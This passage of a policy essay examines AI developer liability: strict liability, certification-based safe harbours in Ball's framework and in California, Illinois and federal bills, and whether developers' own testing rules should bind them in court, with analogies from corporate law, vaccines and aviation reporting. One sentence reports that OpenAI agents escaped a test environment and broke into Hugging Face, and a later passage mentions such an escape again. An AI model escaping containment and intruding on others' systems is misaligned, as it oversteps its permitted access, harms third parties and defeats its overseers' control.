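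Treating frontier AI as abnormally dangerous might help the victims even then. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives storage site in Alaska and blew it up to hide their theft, damaging buildings up to two miles away. The state's supreme court still held the companies in charge of the site strictly liable, because the danger of an explosion was the reason for strict liability. A court that viewed AI in the same way could make the developer in version A pay for a deliberate attack that its model made possible.

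If the developers in versions A and C released identical models, their victims would have much the same product claim, even though the developer in version A tested for a week longer. The extra week would help that developer mainly if it found something to fix.

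## Legal protection in exchange for approved safety practice

A developer can test its model for longer than any of its rivals and still have to pay damages when a user does harm with it. Some proposals would protect a developer from some lawsuits if it meets a safety standard that an approved body has set or checked. These proposals deliberately use the same rules to guide a developer's safety work and to determine what injured people can claim from it in court.

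### Ball's private overseers

The fullest version is Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It concerns tort law, the part of the law that lets people sue over injuries and includes negligence and product liability. The plan works as follows:

1. A legislature creates a public commission, which licenses private overseers that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
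2. Each developer decides whether to join the scheme and, if there are several overseers, which one to use.
3. The overseer writes safety standards that demand more than ordinary care. It certifies developers that meet them and audits each one every year.
4. People hurt by someone else's misuse of a certified developer's model cannot sue the developer in tort.
5. The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the overseer withdraws its certificate.
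6. The commission audits the overseers too. If it revokes an overseer's licence for negligence, every developer that the overseer certified loses protection.

The protection would not cover harm from a company's own use of its models, so OpenAI could not have relied on it after its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. It also would not stop lawsuits under consumer-protection statutes, such as those that state attorneys general brought over OpenAI's safety claims.

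Ball also suggests weaker versions. For example, the protection could apply in full only to incidents that cause less than $500 million in property damage. Above that amount, courts would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, but victims could try to prove otherwise.

### California's SB 813

California's SB 813 started out more generous to developers than Ball's plan. The version analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) would have had the state's Attorney General approve private certifiers. A certificate valid on the day of an injury would have defeated any claim for personal injury or property damage except one for intentional misconduct, so even a reckless developer would have been protected.

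The committee's staff thought that the legal protection would also cover companies that use a certified model. In their example, a company notices serious faults in a certified driving system but still puts cars that use it on the road, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue either the company or the developer.

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace this defence with a presumption, rebuttable by contrary evidence, that a certified developer had taken due care. By January 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption either, according to its history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

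Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The bill (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

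California courts would probably have considered such an audit anyway, so developers gain little new protection. The provision also applies to unfavourable audits, which claimants may sometimes be able to use against the developer.

### The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported

In April 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI was supporting an Illinois bill, SB 3444. Several policy experts told Wired that the bill was more extreme than those OpenAI had backed before, according to the extract in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026).

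The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected developers only from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting, without meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

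A developer would have qualified for protection if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a report on the model. Nobody had to approve the protocol. If the harm in the invented case were large enough, the developer in version B would have lost its protection by breaking its published 21-day rule, while the developer in version C could have kept its protection by publishing a promise to test until its experts were satisfied.

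Under the threshold, a developer whose carelessness led to 99 deaths could have owed damages to every family, while one whose carelessness led to 100 might have owed nothing. Ball's weaker version instead gives the developer less protection as the harm grows. No company could pay for the largest disasters in full, but even partial liability would give it some reason to prevent them.

Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. In May OpenAI told the state senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, the company said it had backed the bill as a step towards national standards and had been silent about the liability provision. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which required developers to publish protocols and reports only if they wanted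 the protection. The bill never left committee, and the senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page.

Illinois passed a different bill, SB 315, with support from both OpenAI and Anthropic. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). These audits are mandatory, rather than something a company does in exchange for legal protection. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

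### Proposals in Congress

The Great American AI Act, the draft that would block some state AI laws for three years, would also require audits. Large developers would have to hire federally licensed verifiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Obernolte's office. The verifiers would check whether a developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

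Developers would get no protection from tort claims in return. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) confirms that people could still bring product liability and other common-law claims. Verifiers, however, would be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. This immunity might make them more willing to judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate, but victims could not sue a verifier that never opened the test logs, and a careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence.

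Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have since introduced the part on audits and transparency as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The rest was still a draft in early December 2026.

Another federal bill does offer developers protection. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield a developer from some lawsuits when a professional, such as a doctor, uses its model to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish technical information about the model, but it would not need anyone to approve its safety practices.

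### Four degrees of protection

Legal protection can range from full immunity to a certificate that a jury may consider or ignore. Suppose an overseer requires 10 days of testing and certifies a developer that tested for 14. A user then causes $2 billion in harm. The victims have good evidence that testing for only 14 days was careless and that another week would have revealed the danger.

As in the earlier negligence example, another week of testing would have cost $6 million and cut the chance of this harm from 1.0% to 0.6%. The last column of the table shows how much the developer could expect to save in damages by testing for the extra week, assuming that it can pay and that courts make it pay only for harm the extra week would have prevented.

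| Protection | What happens to the victims' claim | Most they can recover | Developer's expected saving from another week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | The judge dismisses it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Damages capped at $500 million | They can win in the usual way | $500 million | $2 million |
| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | They can win if their evidence overcomes the presumption | $2 billion | Up to $8 million |
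| Compliance as evidence | The jury weighs the certificate with everything else | $2 billion | Up to $8 million |

With full immunity or the cap, the week costs the developer more than it saves. In the other two rows, it is worth paying for only if victims would win more than 75% of the time, since 75% of $8 million is $6 million.

Claimants in a negligence case already have to prove that the developer was careless. A rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care may therefore add little to their burden if ordinary contrary evidence can overcome it, as under the amended SB 813. The presumption would matter more if claimants needed unusually strong evidence to overcome it, or if they were asking the jury to infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone. It would not defeat strict product liability claims, but a liability cap or full immunity could cover those too.

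### Clear targets and a reason to accept checks

Supporters argue that developers need to know in advance what the law requires. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, points out that juries decide what was reasonable only after someone is hurt. AI changes so quickly that a verdict on old safety tests may not help companies much in deciding which tests to run now. Fathom had a stake in the bill because it hoped to become a certifier, and Ball was a fellow there when he published his plan. Still, this uncertainty is a real problem, especially for a company choosing among untested precautions.

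Ball also thinks lawsuits tend to target the richest company involved, which may not be the one most at fault. He gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built using models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business had harmed someone with Manus, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, even if it had contributed little to the harm.

Ball argues more broadly that AI is a basic technology like the telephone, and that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He imagines a world where humans lack higher intelligence until someone finds a spring whose water provides it and starts selling the water. He thinks it would be absurd to make the seller liable for everything people then did with their intelligence.

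Negligence law, however, would make the seller pay only for harm it could have prevented with reasonable care, for example by refusing to serve a customer who had just announced a plan to poison a town. AI developers already train their models to refuse some requests, but a phone company would have to listen to its customers' calls to do anything similar.

A better argument for protection is that it could make companies more willing to look for danger. If a developer had to run extra tests and deal with the results to get a certificate that protected it in court, it would have less reason to fear that alarming results would help a future claimant. Illinois shows that a state can require audits without taking away anyone's right to sue, but a developer that fears lawsuits may give a compulsory auditor as little information as it can.

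### Lenient overseers and minimal effort

The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards. Ball answers that revoking an overseer's licence would remove protection from all its clients, so a careful developer would avoid an overseer known to be lax. But this threat might be weakest against an overseer that had certified most of the industry, because the commission might hesitate to expose all those companies to lawsuits when only one had failed.

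Approved standards can also become outdated. Ball expects competing private bodies to adapt faster than a government agency. They may, but under the first version of SB 813, a certificate would have protected a developer even if researchers had discovered a new danger the week before the injury. Certificates could lapse when the model or the known risks change, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audit findings, but developers would then have less certainty than they were promised.

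The committee's staff also feared that certified developers would do just enough to keep their certificates. In the invented example, the developer tested for four days longer than its overseer required. With full immunity, the extra four days would bring no legal benefit, so the developer could save money by stopping after 10 days. Ball replies that developers also want a good reputation, particularly with business customers. But if every developer holds a certificate, those customers can't use it to tell which company did more.

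One possible remedy is to set a higher standard as well as a minimum. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a June 2026 version of the bill with an "advanced safety standard" for systems that went well beyond the legal minimum. Legislators removed that standard before the bill passed.

### What happened with vaccines and medical devices

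Victims may get nothing if the law protects the company that harmed them. By the mid-1980s, lawsuits had driven several vaccine manufacturers out of the United States market. Congress addressed both problems in 1986 by setting up a compensation programme, now funded by a tax on each dose. People with certain injuries can claim without proving that anyone was careless, although the law limits payments for death or for pain and suffering to $250,000.

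In return, manufacturers have strong protection from lawsuits. If they followed federal rules, courts normally presume their warnings were adequate. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that people could not sue manufacturers over a vaccine's design.

Ball cites estimates that about 85% of the programme's compensation money reaches victims, compared with roughly half in tort cases, where the rest goes to lawyers and administration. This is good evidence that a fund can deliver money more efficiently than lawsuits, but the estimates don't measure how many injured people the programme turns away. They give limited support to Ball's plan because it would take away victims' claims without creating a fund. A fund for AI would be harder to run, because officials can list the known injuries from a vaccine but not the ways people might misuse a model.

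Makers of some medical devices have similar protection, but no fund compensates injured patients. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a balloon catheter burst in his artery. The Supreme Court held that federal safety approval blocked his claims under state law, because a jury could otherwise impose requirements different from the regulator's. Patients can still sue if the company broke the federal requirements.

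Approval can protect a company from liability even when its product later proves faulty. In 2004 federal regulators approved another Medtronic product, Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, as a change to an earlier device. Medtronic stopped selling it in 2007 because the wires could fracture. In October 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of patients' claims, largely because of the approval. Medtronic agreed that month to pay $268 million to settle thousands of claims, but the law had given those patients little power to demand payment. AI developers change their models far more often than Medtronic changed its wires, so an overseer would constantly have to decide whether a certificate for one version should also cover the next.

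## Should the two standards be kept apart?

If the two standards were kept apart, outsiders would not punish a developer for falling short of its own rules, and the developer would not treat the outsiders' minimum as its goal. This is the opposite of a safe harbour. Legal scholars have defended similar divisions in criminal law and company law, but their reasons only partly apply to AI developers.

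### Two soundproof rooms

Legislators who ban theft tell the public not to steal and tell judges to punish people who do. Jeremy Bentham thought the instruction to judges implied the one to the public, since anyone who hears that judges punish thieves can work out that they should not steal. Dan-Cohen (1984) argues in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* that the instructions to the public, which he calls conduct rules, can differ from the instructions to officials, which he calls decision rules.

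Dan-Cohen imagines the public and officials in separate soundproof rooms, with lawmakers sending different instructions to each. He applies this to duress, when someone commits a crime because another person threatens them. If people know that a threat can excuse a crime, some may give in too easily. But it seems unfair to punish someone for yielding to pressure that the judge might have yielded to as well. With soundproof rooms, lawmakers could tell the public to obey the law whatever the threat, and tell judges not to punish people who gave in.

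In reality, each group can overhear the other's instructions. Dan-Cohen thinks the groups overhear only imperfectly, so the law can still get some of the benefit of the soundproof rooms. He recognises that people might guess the judges' rules by watching whom the judges punish, and he does not claim that lawmakers are entitled to exploit the public's ignorance.

In the case of AI, legislators might tell developers to test every model for 21 days but tell judges to penalise only developers that test for fewer than 10. This would work only if developers did not know about the 10-day rule. A person threatened with a knife is unlikely to think about criminal defences, but a company planning a launch has lawyers whose job is to find out what courts will do, so the rule would be harder to hide from AI developers than from almost anyone else.

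Dan-Cohen also limits his argument to criminal law, where a defendant is unlikely to complain that a judge was more lenient than expected. In a negligence case, an injured person has good reason to complain about leniency towards the developer, because it leaves them without compensation.

### Company directors and the courts

*The Divergence of Standards of Conduct and Standards of Review* (Eisenberg, 1993) distinguishes a standard of conduct, which describes how someone should do their job, from a standard of review, which a court applies when it decides whether to hold them liable. This distinction does not require anyone to be ignorant of the law. *The Duty of Care in American Corporate Law* (Eisenberg, 2004) explains that the two standards coincide for drivers, who should drive carefully and are liable if they do not. The standards often differ for company directors.

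Directors should make reasonable decisions. But if shareholders sue them over a decision that lost the company money, the court applies the business judgment rule, which protects the directors under four conditions:

- They actually made a decision and did not simply fail to act.
- They informed themselves as well as they reasonably thought necessary.
- They acted in good faith.
- They had no financial interest in the matter.

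If these conditions hold, the court asks only whether the decision was rational, a much easier test to pass than reasonableness. Few decisions fail the rationality test. In one case where a decision did, managers knew that a plant could not make a profit, partly because it had no railway siding, but they kept spending the company's money on it and could not explain why.

Courts look more closely at how directors reached a decision. In 1993 Delaware's supreme court refused to apply the rule to the board of Technicolor, a film company, which had approved the company's sale at a meeting called two days earlier. Most of the directors had known little or nothing about the sale until they arrived. Without the rule's protection, the board had to prove that the price was fair, which it later did.

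Eisenberg gives several reasons for judging the decision itself leniently. One is hindsight bias. In an experiment he describes, 112 anaesthesiologists reviewed pairs of case files with identical patients and treatment, but one file in each pair described a temporary injury and the other a permanent one. The doctors' ratings of the treatment shifted by 30% when the injury was permanent. Another reason is that directors' fees are tiny compared with the losses they might have to cover.

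He also thinks strict review would make directors too cautious. In his example, a company can invest $1 million in either of two projects. Project X has a 75% chance of gaining $2 million and a 25% chance of losing the $1 million. Project Y has a 90% chance of gaining $1 million and otherwise breaks even.

- Expected value of X: 0.75 × $2 million − 0.25 × $1 million = $1.25 million
- Expected value of Y: 0.90 × $1 million = $0.9 million

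Shareholders do better with X, especially if they own shares in many companies and can absorb a loss in one. But directors who feared a lawsuit would choose Y, because nobody sues directors for taking too little risk.

This reasoning changes if strangers share the risk. Suppose X also has a 1% chance of doing $100 million of harm to people outside the company, or $1 million on average. X is then worth only $0.25 million to society, less than Y. Shareholders would still prefer X unless the company had to pay for the harm. The business judgment rule lets directors take risks on behalf of people who stand to gain from them, but the victims of an AI model mostly do not. In a later article, Velasco, a law professor at Notre Dame, warns that the rule cannot serve as a general model because it depends on features of business that other relationships tend to lack.

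Hindsight bias is a better reason for leniency towards AI developers, since it affects judgements about them as much as judgements about directors. Eisenberg notes that doctors can often protect themselves from it by showing that they followed accepted practice, but directors seldom can, because almost every business decision is unique. AI developers are somewhere between the two, because they test models repeatedly and in similar ways but have not agreed on how much testing is enough.

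### The duty to monitor

Directors also have to monitor what the company does. The leading case concerned Caremark, a healthcare company that had consulting and research agreements with doctors, some of whom recommended its services to patients on government insurance. Federal law banned paying for such referrals. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud, and the affair cost it about $250 million. Shareholders then sued the directors for failing to prevent it.

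In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing problems to their attention. But he thought they should be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as not trying to set up a system at all. That test is very hard for shareholders to meet.

Delaware courts have since become stricter about risks central to a company's business, such as aircraft safety at Boeing. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) adds that they have extended the duty to senior managers. Directors can choose how to monitor a risk, but Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* advises that they cannot remain passive once a serious one has surfaced. If a company thinks its models could cause a catastrophe, that risk is surely central to its business.

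The board in version B of the invented case might have breached this duty if it had no way of learning that staff had skipped a week of tests, but probably did not if it received the test reports and made a poor decision. The directors owe the duty to the company, so the people the user hurt could not sue them for breaching it.

Kershaw (2025), in *Where Is the Care in Caremark?*, identifies a less obvious drawback of judging directors by good faith. A court that asks only whether directors honestly tried never has to work out what the community expects careful directors to do. Kershaw finds that judges have quietly begun to consider those expectations again in recent cases. If courts judged AI developers only by their good faith, judges would have little reason to explain how much testing a careful developer does, and later developers would learn little from the decisions about how much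 testing to do.

### Is it a duty if nobody enforces it?

In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Three Fiduciaries of Delaware Corporate Law*, law professor Lyman Johnson calls the supposed gap between standards of conduct and standards of review "Eisenberg's error". He argues that the two standards often coincide. Courts have no separate, gentler test, for example, when a director takes a business opportunity that belonged to the company. Johnson thinks the standards also coincide for the duty of care, because the business judgment rule protects only directors who have fulfilled that duty.

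This last point depends on what the duty covers. If the duty requires only that directors prepare carefully, Johnson is right. But Eisenberg thinks they should also decide reasonably, and a director who prepares well and then makes an unreasonable but rational decision falls short of that standard but still wins in court.

Johnson's other objection is more worrying for supporters of separation. He doubts that the higher standard is law at all where the two differ. He cites Lon Fuller's requirement that officials apply the rules they announce, and a theory, described by the philosopher Joseph Raz, that a legal obligation must be backed by a sanction. Johnson would keep the duties and have courts enforce them directly.

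Velasco, in *The role of aspiration in corporate fiduciary duties*, replies that an unenforced duty still binds, because people obey the law for many reasons besides fear of punishment. Mozal similarly argues that Delaware judges' opinions can influence how directors behave even when liability is very unlikely. Velasco rejects Dan-Cohen's soundproof rooms as a justification for lenient review. He thinks courts should be lenient to allow for error, which requires no secrecy.

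Velasco also thinks it is a mistake to divide conduct into what courts punish and what is merely admirable, because there is a third category between them. Suppose courts would penalise a developer that tested for fewer than 10 days, but a careful developer owes the public at least 14. A developer that tested for 12 days would then breach its duty without being penalised.

| Days of testing | Where this falls |
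|---|---|
| 8 | A breach of duty that courts penalise |
| 12 | A breach of duty that courts do not penalise |
| 21 | More than the developer owes |

A developer that tests for 12 days has done wrong, even though nobody will hold it liable. Velasco worries that if courts call the middle zone aspirational, directors will come to treat it as optional. AI developers can come to treat their own commitments the same way. A company's 21-day rule might be what it believes it owes the public or a goal beyond that, and outsiders cannot tell which from the number alone. The company could say which it is when it publishes the rule.

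### The argument for separation

Applied to AI developers, the argument for separation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People inside a developer know more than outsiders and can aim higher than any minimum.
2. Courts judge after the event, with hindsight, and need a minimum whose breach people can prove.
3. If outsiders punish a developer for missing its own higher standard, developers will lower their standards.
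4. So each standard works better if nobody uses it to do the other's job.

The first premise is true, but people who can aim higher may not do so. According to an article in Lawfare, under competitive pressure one developer's irresponsible practices can weaken the others' incentives to be careful. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht's July 2024 prediction that developers' scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Cautious people inside a company may also need outsiders' help. A safety lead asking for another week of tests has a stronger argument if they can warn executives about a fine instead of only reminding them of the company's own rule.

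Hindsight bias is a reason to keep the two standards apart, but a weaker one than it seems. It distorts judgements about whether 14 days of testing was reasonable, but hardly affects judgements about whether a developer tested for the 21 days it had promised, because checking that only requires counting the days. A developer's own rule also has the advantage of being written before the harm, by people who did not know what would happen. If the aim is a standard whose breach can be proved, a precise company rule is often better than reasonable care.

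Punishing developers for breaking their own rules discourages good rules more when the penalty is larger. Suppose a developer expects to fall short of its 21-day rule in one release out of ten. If each failure is a single violation of California's SB 53, which carries a penalty of at most $1 million, the rule costs the developer at most $100,000 per release on average. That may be worth paying for better discipline and more trust from customers.

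If breaking the rule made the developer automatically liable for any harm that followed, having the rule could cost it up to $2 million per release on average (10% × 1.0% × $2 billion). This uses the earlier example, in which a model tested for only 14 days has a 1.0% chance of doing $2 billion of harm. The true figure would be lower because the developer would lose some of those lawsuits even without a rule, but its lawyers would still have a good reason to oppose writing one. The third premise is therefore a much stronger objection to treating a broken rule as proof of negligence than to a modest fine.

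Besides the threat of punishment, the burden of following a standard also puts pressure on developers to weaken it. Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Complete protection from fines and lawsuits would not have removed that pressure, because it came from the burden of following the policy.

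Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. The premises give outsiders a reason not to punish a developer merely for missing a standard higher than the law requires, but they do not show that a jury should never hear about the standard or that critics should ignore it.

### When "internal" becomes a shield

Some critics of Anthropic think it has had the benefits of a public commitment without the obligations. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled many conversations in which Anthropic employees described the old policy as binding and said that outsiders should hold the company to it. A commenter also argued that, because Anthropic could change the policy at any time, it should have said from the start that it was releasing an internal document for transparency and making no promises about the future.

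Karnofsky answered that there was probably some truth in the complaints, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had relied on it. Asking for those specifics is fair if somebody wants compensation, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that the company let people believe something convenient.

Supporters of separation can reply that they want to limit penalties, not criticism, and that outsiders may still blame a company for breaking its word. This reply fails if the company uses a target to recruit staff or reassure customers, then calls the target internal after missing it.

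A more serious difficulty is that outsiders often have no standard to enforce except the developer's own. SB 53 makes developers follow frameworks that they largely write themselves. If California stopped penalising companies for breaking those frameworks and changed nothing else, developers would still have to publish documents and report some incidents, but little in the law would govern how they test their models.

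Financial reporting shows that separating the two standards works only if enforceable external rules exist. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, an independent nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules that auditors check American companies against. Gallagher points out that the companies do not write these rules themselves. Because enforceable rules already exist, a company can set stricter targets for its own accounts without others enforcing them. AI developers have no equivalent body. Until they do, weak enforcement of the rules they set for themselves may protect the public better than strictly separating those rules from an external standard that hardly exists.

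Karnofsky hopes that voluntary practices will become a minimum for regulation, which is close to the opposite of keeping the two standards apart, but the two ideas can work in sequence. Legislators could learn from what the most careful developers do, write a general minimum, and leave each developer free to go further without penalty.

### Partial separation

A compromise is to let a company's own rules count as evidence without letting them set the legal standard, as courts in Florida and Indiana already do. If courts excluded the rules altogether, a company could argue that three weeks of testing was impractical even though its own handbook required it.

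But jurors may find the judge's instruction hard to follow. Eisenberg notes that people in experiments were influenced by how a decision turned out even when told to ignore the outcome. Jurors who hear that a company broke its own safety rule may likewise find the company careless for that reason alone. Judges could reduce this danger by asking for evidence of why the company wrote the rule. The rule deserves a lot of weight if testers had often found serious problems in the third week, but very little if an executive picked 21 days because it sounded thorough.

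Partial separation also leaves developers with some reason not to write rules, since a broken rule can still be used against them in court. Courts could offset this by letting jurors consider why a company had no rule. The developer in version C might have a good reason, such as that its experts chose the length of each test according to what the model could do. If nobody there had thought about how long to test, the missing rule would be evidence against the developer.

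### Reporting mistakes without punishment

Aviation and medicine have tried to separate safety work from punishment in another way, by protecting people who report mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned only its own pilots. *NASA ASRS Reports*, published by the American pilots' association AOPA, explains that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting system after the crash investigation exposed how little information people in aviation shared.

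The FAA punishes pilots who break its rules, so it asked NASA to receive safety reports instead. NASA removes names and other identifying details before publishing what it learns, and it has never breached the reports' confidentiality. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not seek the reports or use them to punish anyone, except when they concern crimes or accidents.

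Pilots also get something in return for reporting. The FAA may still find that they broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence if they meet these conditions:

- They broke the rule inadvertently.
- The violation did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that they were unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found them in violation during the previous five years.
- They reported the incident to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

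AOPA says that pilots often file reports to get this protection. That self-interested motive does not make the information less useful. The protection is narrower than immunity, because the FAA can investigate any violation it learns about from another source. NASA warns people not to use the system to report accidents or crimes, because it passes those reports to the authorities with names attached.

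Denmark offers unusually clear evidence that protection encourages reporting. After a 2001 law let air traffic controllers report incidents confidentially and without punishment, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Incidents themselves can't have risen 60-fold in a year, so most of the increase must have come from controllers reporting what they would previously have kept quiet. It is harder to show how many accidents this prevented, because accidents were already rare and aircraft and training were improving at the same time.

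Hospitals have had less success. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events that harmed patients on Medicare, the government insurance programme for older people. Staff had often not recognised the other events as something they should report, and a promise not to punish people does little to fix that.

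Congress's 2005 law protecting reports to patient safety organisations may still have helped. By 2019 more than half of general hospitals worked with such an organisation, and 80% of those told the inspector general that the organisation's feedback had helped to prevent further harm. That figure reflects the hospitals' opinions, not a measured fall in injuries. But Florida's supreme court held in 2017 that the law did not protect reports that state law already required hospitals to make. A similar law for AI might fail to protect the incident reports that SB 53 requires.

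AI developers would find NASA's system hard to copy. Thousands of pilots might have made a particular mistake, but only a few companies train frontier models, so a report about an agent that escaped from a test environment could identify its developer even without a name. The developer in version B would also not qualify for protection like the pilots'. If it skipped the third week to launch on time, it did so deliberately, and once a user had done serious harm, the case would be closer to an accident than a near miss. Protected reporting would be more useful for an engineer who discovered before launch that a test had not run properly and wanted other companies to check their own tests.

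Aviation also provides only limited support for separating the two standards. Pilots who report to NASA must still follow the FAA's rules, and the FAA still punishes those it catches breaking them deliberately. The system separates the information people volunteer from the evidence authorities use against them. AI developers could have that kind of protection while courts and regulators still held them to the developers' own published rules.

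### What each view implies for versions B and C

In versions B and C, both developers tested for 14 days, and only the one in B had a 21-day rule.

| View | B: broke its 21-day rule | C: had no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Complete separation | Outsiders ask only whether 14 days was enough, and the broken rule is the company's own business | Outsiders ask the same question and should reach the same answer |
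| Lenient review, as for directors | A court mainly asks how executives decided to drop the third week | A court mainly asks how executives decided that 14 days was enough |
| Johnson's single standard | The developer is liable if 14 days fell short of its duty | The same, because the duty does not depend on having a rule |
| Velasco's three zones | If developers owe the public 21 days, it did wrong even if no court will penalise it | It did the same wrong |
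| Partial separation | The rule helps to show what the developer knew and could do | The jury can ask why there was no rule |

Keeping the standards completely separate treats the two developers most equally, but it means ignoring evidence that might show both were careless. If the rule in B was based on years of test results, those results are a reason to think that 14 days was too short for C's identical model too. A court hearing the case against C could learn this only if B's developer had written down its reasons and somebody could obtain them.

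Lenient review could even leave B's developer worse off than C's for a reason unrelated to the rule. Suppose B's executives dropped the third week without asking the testers, while C's spent a day with their testers before settling on 14 days. A court that looked mainly at the process would find more to criticise in B, although the victims were equally protected in both versions. That may be a fair way to judge the executives, but it gives victims of equally dangerous releases different chances of compensation.

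Partial separation seems the best of these options for a court. It lets the victims in B use what the developer knew, without making the developer's rule binding merely because the developer wrote it down. It also stops the developer in C from presenting its silence as proof that it had nothing to explain.
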